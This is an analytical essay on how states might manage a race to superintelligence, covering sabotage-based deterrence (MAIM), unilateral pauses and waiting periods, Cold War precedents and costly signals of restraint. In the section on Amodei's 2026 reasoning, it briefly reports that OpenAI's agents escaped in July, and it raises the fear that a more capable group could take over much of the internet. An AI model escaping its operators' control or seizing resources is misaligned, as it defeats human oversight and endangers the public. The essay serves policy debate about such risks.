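This deals with only part of the list. A saboteur must still recognize a dangerous project and be able to disable it. Knowing who was responsible also matters more than Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge, because they want the first, limited attacks to warn the rival that it has crossed a line. If a training run fails and nobody can identify why, the developers lose some time but learn nothing about what China will tolerate. The United States might also blame China for sabotage that Russia carried out.

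Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. In his view, the Cold War did not become open war because neither side could launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM makes first strikes the ordinary means of enforcement. An older proposal, closer to the nuclear model, would use the threat of retaliation to protect the AI projects that MAIM leaves exposed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) recounts a 2022 suggestion by Baum and colleagues that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure.

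### Where to draw the line

A *red line* is an act that a state says will trigger its response. Abecassis argues that a red line is useful only if the rival cannot get what it wants without crossing it, the other side can tell when the rival has crossed it, and both understand where it is. He considers the lack of such a line MAIM's main weakness.

Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. Research in which people use AI as an assistant would not count. But companies automate their research gradually, so a state could approach a full recursion through a series of steps, each too small to justify an attack, which strategists call *salami slicing*. The problem has become more pressing since Hendrycks proposed the line. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that AI coding agents already had a crucial role in AI engineering, and that the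 early stages of a self-reinforcing process were arguably visible. Whether a project has crossed the line now depends almost entirely on whether its research is "fully" automated, so a company could keep a few employees to approve the systems' decisions and deny that it had crossed.

A government might instead object to a model that is *capable* of autonomous research, before anyone uses it that way. Abecassis sees problems with this too. A model that improves at programming in general will usually improve at AI research as well, so the government would also be objecting to much ordinary development. Developers have trouble predicting what their next model will be able to do, and foreign spies are unlikely to do better. Developers can also add abilities after the main training is over.

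Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need precise lines. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney similarly notes that nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew there would be no response. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague, and give "AGI" as an example.

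These comparisons are less helpful than they look. A blackout or an aircraft crossing a border is obvious, but a government might have to infer from stolen documents that a recursion had begun. Rivals may also have had other reasons for leaving the power grid alone. And the American warning about cyberattacks, if it is effective, may deter the sabotage that MAIM relies on. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review contained such a warning, so China might fear a nuclear response to an attack on American data centers.

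Even a clear line would be of little use if a recursion finished before anyone could respond. Abecassis thinks this is possible. Hendrycks and Khoja, who describe his scenario as lasting days to weeks, answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Their answer is reasonable if the only option is a single prepared attack, but an escalation ladder takes longer. The lagging state has to detect the recursion, convince its leaders, try a limited step, wait for the rival's reaction and decide whether to go further. A recursion of two or three months might leave time for only part of this.

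Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centers. Other states can watch factories and data centers more easily than they can judge what a model can do. But a line that early would prevent advanced AI altogether and make everybody wait longer for its benefits, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to manage its development. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier lines, and think the transparency measures they recommend would help enforce them.

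It is also unclear how states would obtain that transparency. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish what it cannot detect without inspections. It could threaten other targets until the rival let inspectors in, but states have strong reasons to resist that kind of blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja would start from espionage and add verification later. This avoids the circularity if espionage is already good enough to support the first threats, but Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) disputes that it is.

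### Why a threatened state might carry on

In March 2025, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND raised an objection that would apply even if the line were clear and the spies were excellent. They observed in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that halting a project would have "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack". Since the state loses its project either way, it may as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

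Suppose, for illustration, that a project costs 1 unit and superintelligence is worth 100. A state that stops gets nothing, while one that continues gains 99 if it succeeds and loses 1 if sabotage stops it. Continuing is the better bet unless the sabotage has more than a 99 percent chance of working.

Abecassis uses the standard distinction between *deterrence by denial*, which discourages an act by making it likely to fail, and *deterrence by punishment*, which threatens some further harm. Sabotaging an AI project is denial, and he doubts that it can do more than delay a determined state, which could repair the damage and resume from its last saved progress. A delay is not a strong deterrent if winning would bring lasting dominance. In the simulated crises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. He had not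 yet seen sabotage, or even physical strikes, stop development in a simulation. He admits that this is a small sample, and a simulation's outcome depends heavily on its designers' assumptions.

A state can make its threat more effective by adding punishment. If sabotage came with a further loss of 50 units in the example above, a 66 percent chance of success would be enough to deter the rival. Adding punishment also extends the threat to targets outside the AI project, which makes a wider war more likely. Abecassis therefore regards denial as the more stable kind of deterrence but fears that it would be too weak.

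The numbers also show two ways MAIM could work without punishment. First, leaders may dislike gambling with a huge investment, and so give up a project even when the average return favors it. Second, stopping may be worth more than nothing. If both states agreed to stop, and each valued the resulting security at 40 units, sabotage would need only a 59 percent chance of success to deter. A threat of sabotage therefore deters much better when the state making it also offers restraint. If that state keeps racing while demanding that its rival stop, stopping looks like surrender.

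Hendrycks and Khoja instead respond that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. If other governments threatened to sabotage recursion in particular, it might choose a less dangerous way of developing AI. And if it ignored every warning and fortified its data centers, its intentions would be clear, so other states could "justifiably consider sober next steps".

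The first two points are sound, though they describe slowing a race rather than deterring one. The third is more doubtful. A state may fortify a data center because it fears the attack that its rivals threaten under MAIM. A rival that treats fortification as proof of aggression makes the mistake that Jervis identified in the security dilemma. Hendrycks and Khoja also do not say what the next steps would be, and if those steps mean war, the threat becomes one of punishment.

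### Whether the threats would make war more likely

Rehman and his colleagues thought MAIM would be dangerous as well as ineffective. They warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government would study the other's AI work with near paranoia, unsure when the critical moment had come. Mazarr, one of the three, has since added that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A government that tried to carry out its threat might therefore start a war and still fail to stop the project.

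Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. With or without MAIM, sudden breakthroughs and poor intelligence about rivals' projects would frighten governments. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Clear escalation ladders and regular talks would at least give frightened governments options short of war. Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the charge that threatening sabotage is coercive, because they see it as self-defense against a state that seeks total dominance.

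Who is right depends on what governments would do without MAIM. If they would attack anyway when they felt desperate, they are better off with options for limited attacks and a habit of talking to each other. If they would have ignored or tolerated the danger, teaching them to see a large training run as an attack could cause a war that would not otherwise have happened. The recommendation to strengthen MAIM therefore rests partly on the forecast that governments would attack anyway. The argument about self-defense does not settle much, because the United States would decide how to respond to a strike on its data centers, and it might regard them as ordinary commercial property.

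### Delaney's estimate

Delaney has assigned rough probabilities to the forecast. He assumes that the United States leads and China might sabotage its project, though the same reasoning could apply with the roles reversed. His argument has three premises.

1. China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Either the Communist Party would lose power or China would cease to be a great power. Delaney gives this about 70 percent.
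2. If so, China attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months. He gives this about 60 percent.
3. If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a third world war. He gives this about 60 percent too.

Multiplying the three gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or roughly 25 percent.

The first premise could be false because many influential people in China doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence, or because Beijing trusts its nuclear weapons to protect it. Delaney still thinks the premise is likely true, since he expects China to watch American progress closely and to become more alarmed as AI improves. On the second premise, he thinks China would take large risks to preserve its sovereignty and would not rely on American goodwill. But China would also fear escalation, and it might believe it could catch up by copying or stealing American models.

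The third premise rests mainly on the American public, which Delaney expects to care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. China might also make it easier for the United States to back down by offering to limit its own AI. But American hawks could present any concession as weakness, and China has issued so many "final warnings" that American officials might mistake a real one for a bluff.

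Delaney calls the premises largely independent, though he also notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Multiplying his probabilities gives the correct chance that all three premises are true however closely they are connected, because he estimates the second probability assuming the first premise is true, and the third assuming the first two are.

The connection does make the third number harder to estimate. Suppose an American government is equally likely to be one that would back down or one that would not, and China can partly tell which. China attacks with 80 percent probability in the first case and 40 percent in the second, or 60 percent overall. Because China mostly attacks governments it expects to back down, the United States backs down after two-thirds of attacks. Someone who overlooked this would estimate a 30 percent chance that China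 attacks and the United States backs down, when the chance is 40 percent.

A larger problem is that the second premise requires attacks that cause a real delay. If MAIM worked perfectly, the United States would foresee the sabotage and decide not to race, so there would be no attack. Delaney mentions this possibility, but his calculation leaves it out. The calculation also understates the chance of a delay. His 25 percent is the chance that China attacks and the United States then gives in, but on his own numbers there is a 42 percent chance that Chinese attacks set American AI back by six months, whether or not the United States gives in.

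The result is also sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. Raising each by ten points gives 39 percent, and lowering each by ten gives 15. Delaney's estimate is more useful for identifying where people disagree than for predicting the outcome. Mazarr, for instance, would probably reject the first premise, while Abecassis has more doubts about whether attacks would stop a determined state.

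### Whether states should want it

A person could accept Delaney's estimate and still disagree with him about whether 25 percent is too low or too high. He compares three outcomes. MAIM could escalate into nuclear war, it could produce a negotiated slowdown, or China could do nothing while the United States built superintelligence alone. The value of a slowdown depends on how much the extra time helps researchers solve *alignment*, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, and on how good a future shared with China would be.

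Suppose researchers have an 80 percent chance of solving alignment after a slowdown and a 50 percent chance without one. If failure is worth nothing, a slowdown is better as long as a shared future is worth more than five-eighths as much as one that America dominates. But the chance of nuclear war counts against MAIM. People who expect alignment to be easy, or think Chinese influence would be disastrous, will reach a different answer from people who fear a race would end in loss of control.

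Wildeford and Delaney write that if the United States rejected MAIM, it could commit to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, fortify its data centers and hide its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without good coordination, and it would keep open the chance of an American victory. It is nearly the opposite of what MAIM requires, so a government could not easily pursue both. Research on verification would be useful under either policy.

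### Changes to the proposal

In their September 2025 reply, Hendrycks and Khoja expect less of MAIM than the comparison with MAD might suggest. They present it as a temporary way to hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify. Its simplest form needs no treaty, while the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They also say that MAIM need not prevent superintelligence to be worth having. These changes make MAIM easier to argue for, but a government deciding whether to leave its laboratories vulnerable would want to know which version it was accepting.

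In an essay from early 2026, Mazarr goes further and proposes replacing the threat with a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress. He also wants each country to make itself harder to hurt. His main reason is that he expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and through many small steps, so that no single moment would give one country complete control. He concedes that governments could become much more frightened if a sharp threshold did appear. The promise would be hardest to keep then, which is also when MAIM's advocates would expect sabotage to begin.

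## Slowing down or stopping alone

A state could limit its own AI development without waiting for a deal, rather than racing or threatening sabotage, which give its rival more to fear. It might delay each new model by a few weeks or halt frontier research completely. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls the ability to do this *capability restraint*. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, thinks safe development depends on this ability, progress in safety research, and good judgment about how risky the next step would be.

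### What a state gains by holding back

A country whose companies never build a superintelligence cannot lose control of one, which matters even to a government that cares only about its own citizens. If that country is ahead, stopping also delays the arrival of the first dangerous system anywhere in the world. But Chinese developers trail American ones by roughly seven months, so if the United States stopped and China continued at its usual pace, the delay would be only about seven months.

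Carlsmith thinks people often lose sight of how simple the case for restraint is. He says that anyone who admits a race might leave too little time for safety research, but still rejects restraint, has in effect decided that if it does, "our plan is to die". Some people inside the laboratories have similar worries. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

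Restraint may also reassure the rival. A government that wanted to dominate others would be unlikely to stop while it was ahead, so a visible halt is evidence of more modest aims and should make a preventive attack less tempting. But Beijing might attribute an American halt to an accident or to domestic politics. It would also have trouble confirming that the research had stopped because, as Carlsmith notes, work on algorithms is much harder to monitor than access to computing power.

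If the leading state slows down, its rival might too. A government that races only because it fears being left behind can slow down once the leader does, but one that wants supremacy will see a chance to get ahead. Whether it is rational to slow down alone therefore depends partly on the rival's motives.

### Restraint that pays whatever the rival does

Some precautions are worth taking even if the rival ignores them. Protecting model weights keeps them from Chinese intelligence as well as from criminals. Testing can catch dangerous behavior before release, and incident reports let other companies fix the same fault. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised in September that Anthropic would admit *embedded evaluators* without waiting for competitors to do the same. These are outside researchers who have roughly the access of an employee and check whether the company follows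 its own safety rules.

Good practices can spread between companies through hiring. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits tell them it was the reason. This is plausible for companies that compete for the same engineers, but it gives less reason to expect imitation from Chinese laboratories, which hire largely from a different pool, or from the Chinese government.

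Muhammad Amir argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* that states should focus on restraints that benefit each of them regardless of what the other does. His two examples are requiring a human to authorize any use of lethal force and setting up direct lines between governments for crises. Neither fits that description very well. A military whose enemy reacts in seconds has a reason to stop waiting for human approval, and a crisis line is useless unless the other government answers. Security and testing are better examples.

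The value of a US halt depends largely on whether China also stops. If both countries stop, they can take the time they need, but if the United States stops alone, it gains a few months before China catches up.

The easiest precautions, such as protecting models and testing them carefully, reassure a rival least, because a state that planned to dominate it would take them too. Better security might even alarm a rival that had been counting on espionage or sabotage. To show that its aims are limited, a state has to give up something it values, but not so much that it would be ruined if the rival cheated.

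### Osgood's scheme

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to do this, called *graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction* (GRIT). He thought the Cold War powers were so suspicious of each other that either would dismiss a single concession as a trick, but that a series of concessions would be harder to dismiss.

In Osgood's scheme, a state first announces that it intends to reduce tension. It then takes a series of small steps, announcing each in advance and inviting the rival to respond, but without making the step conditional on a response. Each step should be easy for the rival to check. The state carries out every step on schedule and continues for some time even if the rival does not reciprocate. If the rival does, the next steps can be larger. If the rival tries to take advantage, the state firmly resists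 that move and then resumes its initiatives. Throughout, it keeps enough military strength to defend itself and to retaliate against a nuclear attack.

Osgood's state is more patient than one that simply copies its rival's last move. Two states that copy each other can remain hostile indefinitely, because neither will make the first concession. But patience also lets a rival accept several concessions without returning any before the state gives up on it.

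### Four Cold War cases

On June 10, 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed his speech in full. Ten days later the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and on August 5 they and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), treated these months as a trial of ideas much like Osgood's.

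The trial was fairly easy. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous October, and they had been negotiating over a test ban since 1958. Kennedy also gave up little, because the United States had just finished a large series of atmospheric tests and could continue testing underground. Both countries kept testing underground for decades, so the exchange improved relations much more than it slowed the arms race.

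On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the destruction of American stocks and limited research to defense. His advisers thought such weapons added little to a nuclear-armed country's strength and might be more useful to poorer states. The Soviet Union seemed to respond well, joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975.

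The Soviet government secretly expanded its own biological weapons program, much of it through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization founded in the early 1970s. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later recalled believing that the United States was still running a program of its own. Nixon's renunciation was genuine and public, but he failed to convince some of the people he most needed to reassure. AI research might present the same difficulty, because a government could sign an agreement, close its most visible projects and continue the work elsewhere.

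The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join him. The Reagan administration refused, saying that the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests, that a ban would be hard to verify, and that the United States still needed to test its weapons. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, and in 1986 he let American scientists install seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site. The United States carried out more than twenty tests during the moratorium. The Soviet Union resumed testing on February 26, 1987.

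Gorbachev had followed much of Osgood's advice. He stopped testing publicly, kept the halt going for almost 19 months, and made it easier to check. The United States still did not stop its own tests, because the Reagan administration wanted to test for reasons that Soviet goodwill did not remove. An American pause in AI could fail in the same way if Beijing wanted advanced AI for its economy or its army, and not only out of fear of the United States. The Soviet Union still had thousands of working warheads when Gorbachev's halt failed. By contrast, a 19-month pause in AI would be more than twice as long as the American lead.

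**Bush and Gorbachev in 1991.** On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps. Gorbachev did so on October 5, and Yeltsin extended the commitments in January 1992. The two sides withdrew thousands of warheads from service without negotiating a treaty, which might have taken years.

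Both leaders had other reasons to act. Hard-liners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and Washington feared that a collapsing Soviet state would lose track of its warheads. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved in July, so many of the American weapons no longer had a purpose. The exchange was fast, but neither side arranged inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises.

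The 1991 initiatives are the most encouraging of the four cases for AI, because they were driven by fear of losing control of dangerous weapons. If China is as afraid of losing control of superintelligence as the United States is, it may welcome an American pause as an excuse for its own. In all four cases, however, the state that moved first kept enough weapons to deter an attack even if the other side cheated. The United States would have similar security after halting its AI development only if its nuclear arsenal could still protect it from a country with superintelligence.

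### The objection that a pause wastes the lead

Some critics of pausing alone expect a pause to be essential one day, and want the leader to save its lead for it. Extra time will probably be most useful late in development, when safety researchers have the most capable systems to work with. But the leader can pause then only for about as long as its lead lasts. If an earlier pause has used up that lead, it must either press on or let its rival overtake it. The rival, now with a real chance of winning, may also take more risks.

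Writers have mostly debated this objection as it applies to companies. In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander criticized what he called *SURA* ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the position that AI companies should stop at once whatever their competitors do. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes the alternative that Alexander wants to keep open. Companies that take alignment seriously would widen their lead for now, pause together just before AI became dangerously superintelligent, and then work on safety until competitors had almost caught up. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by an AI company, argues similarly that trailing companies would catch up if the leaders paused now.

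The objection is more serious for states, because American rules would not bind Chinese companies. Anthropic concluded, in a passage the Council on Foreign Relations quotes, that a meaningful slowdown would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree. Carlsmith adds that restraint can give ground to authoritarian governments, or provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer. It can also create an *overhang*, a stock of unused advances that developers apply all at once when the pause ends.

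How much of its lead a state loses by pausing early depends on how fast the follower keeps developing AI during the pause. Suppose a month of pausing now is worth 1 unit of safety to the United States, and a month just before superintelligence is worth 3. If China continues at full speed, each month of pausing now shortens the US lead by a month, which leaves one less month for pausing later. The United States gives up 3 units to gain 1. But if the US pause slows China to a quarter of its usual speed, each month shortens the lead by only a quarter of a month, and the United States gives up 0.75 units to gain 1. Pausing now is the better choice as long as China slows to less than a third of its usual speed.

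China might well slow down somewhat, because its developers would have no new American models to copy and would have to make more of the discoveries themselves. But it seems less likely that they would lose two-thirds of their speed, since they would still have their own researchers and chips, and the effect would fade as they approached the frontier. Beijing might also feel less need to hurry. Americans can judge how likely that is by asking what Washington would do if China stopped first. Some officials would want to negotiate, but many would probably want to extend the American lead.

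The calculation also assumes that the United States would use its lead for a pause later. The record of American companies gives little reason for confidence, and a government that refused to pause with a seven-month lead might find pausing even harder when superintelligence seemed close. If there is only a 50% chance that it would pause later, the expected loss from using up the lead now is halved. An early pause is then worthwhile if China slows to less than two-thirds of its usual speed, which is easier to imagine.

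Another reply is that a pause can be conditional. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading company stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if others do not follow. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. A government could similarly announce a halt of, say, two months and explain what response would persuade it to extend the halt. If China ignored the announcement, the United States would have lost at most about two months of its lead.

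Irving acknowledges that a conditional pause is harder to manage in one respect, because someone has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others are following. Gorbachev faced a simpler problem because American nuclear tests were easy to detect. If Beijing published new safety rules while its companies kept training, Washington would have to decide whether that counted as following. A government would be tempted to say no if its technology industry was putting pressure on it, or yes if it had staked its reputation on the pause.

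Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the reasoning behind saving a lead. He sees little practical difference between Alexander's careful plan and cruder calls for American supremacy, because in both "the good guys" accelerate to stay ahead of the bad ones. Most rivals believe they are the good ones, so this is a poor rule for everyone to follow. The objection is stronger for states than for companies. Chinese leaders could use Alexander's argument word for word, and they could not know whether an American government was saving its lead for safety or for conquest.

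Others think the calculation misses the moral point. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. This leaves open what a government should do if it expects its rival to build the same thing a few months later. Mowshowitz adds that the practical disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Alexander also supports a global pause.

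The objection is persuasive against a long American halt that would continue regardless of what China did. It is much weaker against a short pause with a clear end, particularly if the pause also slows Chinese developers.

### The American debate in 2026

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It appeared on July 28 with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* points out that the signatories wanted Washington to help develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Carlsmith had made a similar case in March for "building the brakes" before deciding whether to use them.

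The government already had one rather crude way to restrain AI companies. In June the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. Fortune (2026) reports that the suspension lasted several weeks and that officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Anthropic said that other companies' systems could already reproduce the vulnerability that had worried officials. The orders showed that Washington could act quickly against a company, but they restricted the use of finished models and did not stop anyone from developing new ones.

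By September Amodei had moved from preparing for a slowdown to calling for one. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, which made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet. He thought pausing in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Now he believed an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

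The United States could not get that much time by itself, since its lead is closer to half a year. Amodei's plan therefore also called for democratic governments to coordinate with their companies, and then to try to coordinate with China. He has not proposed that the United States simply stop, and in his November essay he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that it can be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Amodei answers worries about China by arguing that the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that there are other ways to hold China back.

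**Waiting periods.** To prevent a full intelligence recursion, Amodei proposed a law in the November essay that would make developers wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will wait only 14 days, as an experiment. It has also postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to at least January (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Amodei says even this six-week delay is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

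Slowing down or stopping alone would delay dangerous AI by less time than the slowdown or pause lasts. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives median estimates from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
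| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimates for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The 14-day estimates assume that the wait lasts throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland expects Anthropic's six-week postponement to delay dangerous capabilities by only a few days, because other research continues in the meantime.

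A legal waiting period would apply equally to all American companies, but the United States would still be acting alone. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up between half and three-quarters of a seven-month lead. The lead might shrink by less in practice, because Chinese companies would also have to wait longer for new American models to copy.

Lifland would go further and have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. He thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead allows, so only such an agreement can provide enough time. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. The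 pause comes before the talks because an American government that asked for restraint while racing would be less believable. Since the pause is meant to lead to an agreement, its value depends heavily on whether one follows.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly short. If six more generations of models led to a point of no return, and nobody made progress during the waits, the policy would gain 84 days. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do, so Anthropic should at least adopt the longer wait, even alone. Anthropic could reply that a company that fell behind would lose its influence over the others. BNN Bloomberg sees the difference between the two waiting periods as a sign of pressure from investors, which is probably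 also a real reason, though a less noble one.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a system for reviewing models. A company that broke the law could be dissolved, and a person could face up to 20 years in prison. The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

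The bill would make the United States stop before it had secured any agreement. The ban would be permanent and the pause would last until American regulators were ready, whatever China did. The objection about wasting a lead therefore applies more strongly to the bill than to Irving's conditional pause. The bill also defines superintelligence very broadly, as any system that can match people across a wide range of tasks. That is closer to the usual meaning of AGI, and a prosecutor might argue that some current models already qualify.

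The Washington Free Beacon's article, published before this bill, attacked an earlier proposal by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to ban construction of more AI computing power in the United States. It called such restraint "unilateral disarmament" and warned that other countries would overtake American companies. The comparison fits a ban on new data centers better than a waiting period. A country that disarms gives up weapons it already has, whereas American companies could keep using their existing models, including for defense against hackers, while they waited to build the next ones.

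## Promising not to exploit a lead

A state that slows down gives up some of its lead. It could instead keep building AI and try to convince its rival that it would never use that AI to destroy the rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes how the United States could attempt this. The paper calls the strategy *restraint*, although it involves no pause in development. The United States would rule out only *trampling*, which the paper defines as using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. It could still use AI to grow richer than China.

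Chinese leaders who believed the promise would have less reason to launch a preventive attack. Patell and Guest therefore reject the charge that restraint is a concession to adversaries. A war with China would be extremely damaging for the United States even if it had a good chance of winning, so the promise serves American interests if avoiding that war matters more than keeping the option to exploit a lead. They argue only that governments should weigh restraint against other ways to reduce the risk of war, not that it is the best one.

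The government would have to make the promise, even though private companies build the leading models, because it can buy what they develop. Foreign officials may also see little difference between the companies and the government. For example, Chinese military researchers linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo system played Go better than any human, to the power of the American state.

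### Two reasons to doubt the promise

A weak state can make promises that it will have no reason to keep once it is strong. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift problem*. The threat of losing trade or damaging its reputation might restrain the United States today, but only because it still needs other countries. The political scientist Robert Powell showed in 2006 that a shift in power can lead to war even between states that know everything about each other.

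Intentions can also change, which Patell and Guest call the *type shift problem*. A president who meant the promise will leave office, and leaders who stay may want more once domination looks easy. Nobody has ever held that much power, so an official's past conduct is a weak guide to how they would use it.

Ukraine's experience with Russia illustrates both problems. In 1994, when Russia was weak, it pledged to respect Ukraine's borders as Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Twenty years later, with a stronger army and a different president, Russia seized Crimea.

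### Four kinds of costly signal

A government that planned to dominate China would readily deny it, so a denial alone is weak evidence. A *costly signal* is a statement or action that has a cost for the state making it, which can make it more believable. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) sorts these signals by when the state incurs the cost and whether the final cost depends on what the state does later. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied the four resulting types to AI in a 2023 brief, *Decoding Intentions*. The table combines the brief's examples with those of Patell and Guest.

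| Signal | When the state pays | Does keeping the promise reduce the cost? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge to use AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building expensive facilities for testing AI systems |
| Installment costs | Later, often over years | No | Maintaining a system that accounts for the use of AI chips in data centers |
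| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it gets some or all of the cost back | Handing assets to a third party, which returns them if the state keeps its word |

Public pledges constrain governments through *audience costs*, the damage leaders suffer at home and abroad when they break their word. But these costs may be small in this case. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, particularly if the United States gained from it. Foreign governments might have little leverage over a United States that had become dominant.

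Reducible costs avoid this weakness because the state has already handed over a material penalty. Quek developed the idea for threats. A government that builds bomb shelters pays for them now but would lose fewer people in a war, so its threat to fight becomes more believable. Patell and Guest reverse the idea by letting the state recover its costs if it keeps the peace.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to these signals. In 2017, Quek asked 1,707 American adults about a country that threatened war over territory. The signal cost the country 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and participants judged how likely the country was to carry out the threat. High costs made the threat more credible for all four types of signal, but low costs did so only when they were reducible. This is mildly encouraging for schemes that hold assets as security. But Quek tested threats rather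 than promises, and neither country in the scenario was about to become too powerful to punish.

Political leaders can interpret the same signal differently. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament and found that both tying hands and sunk costs affected how resolved a state seemed. The members' belief in the signals varied with their views on foreign policy, but not with their military or political experience. An American signal might similarly reassure some Chinese leaders but not others.

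### How large the penalty must be

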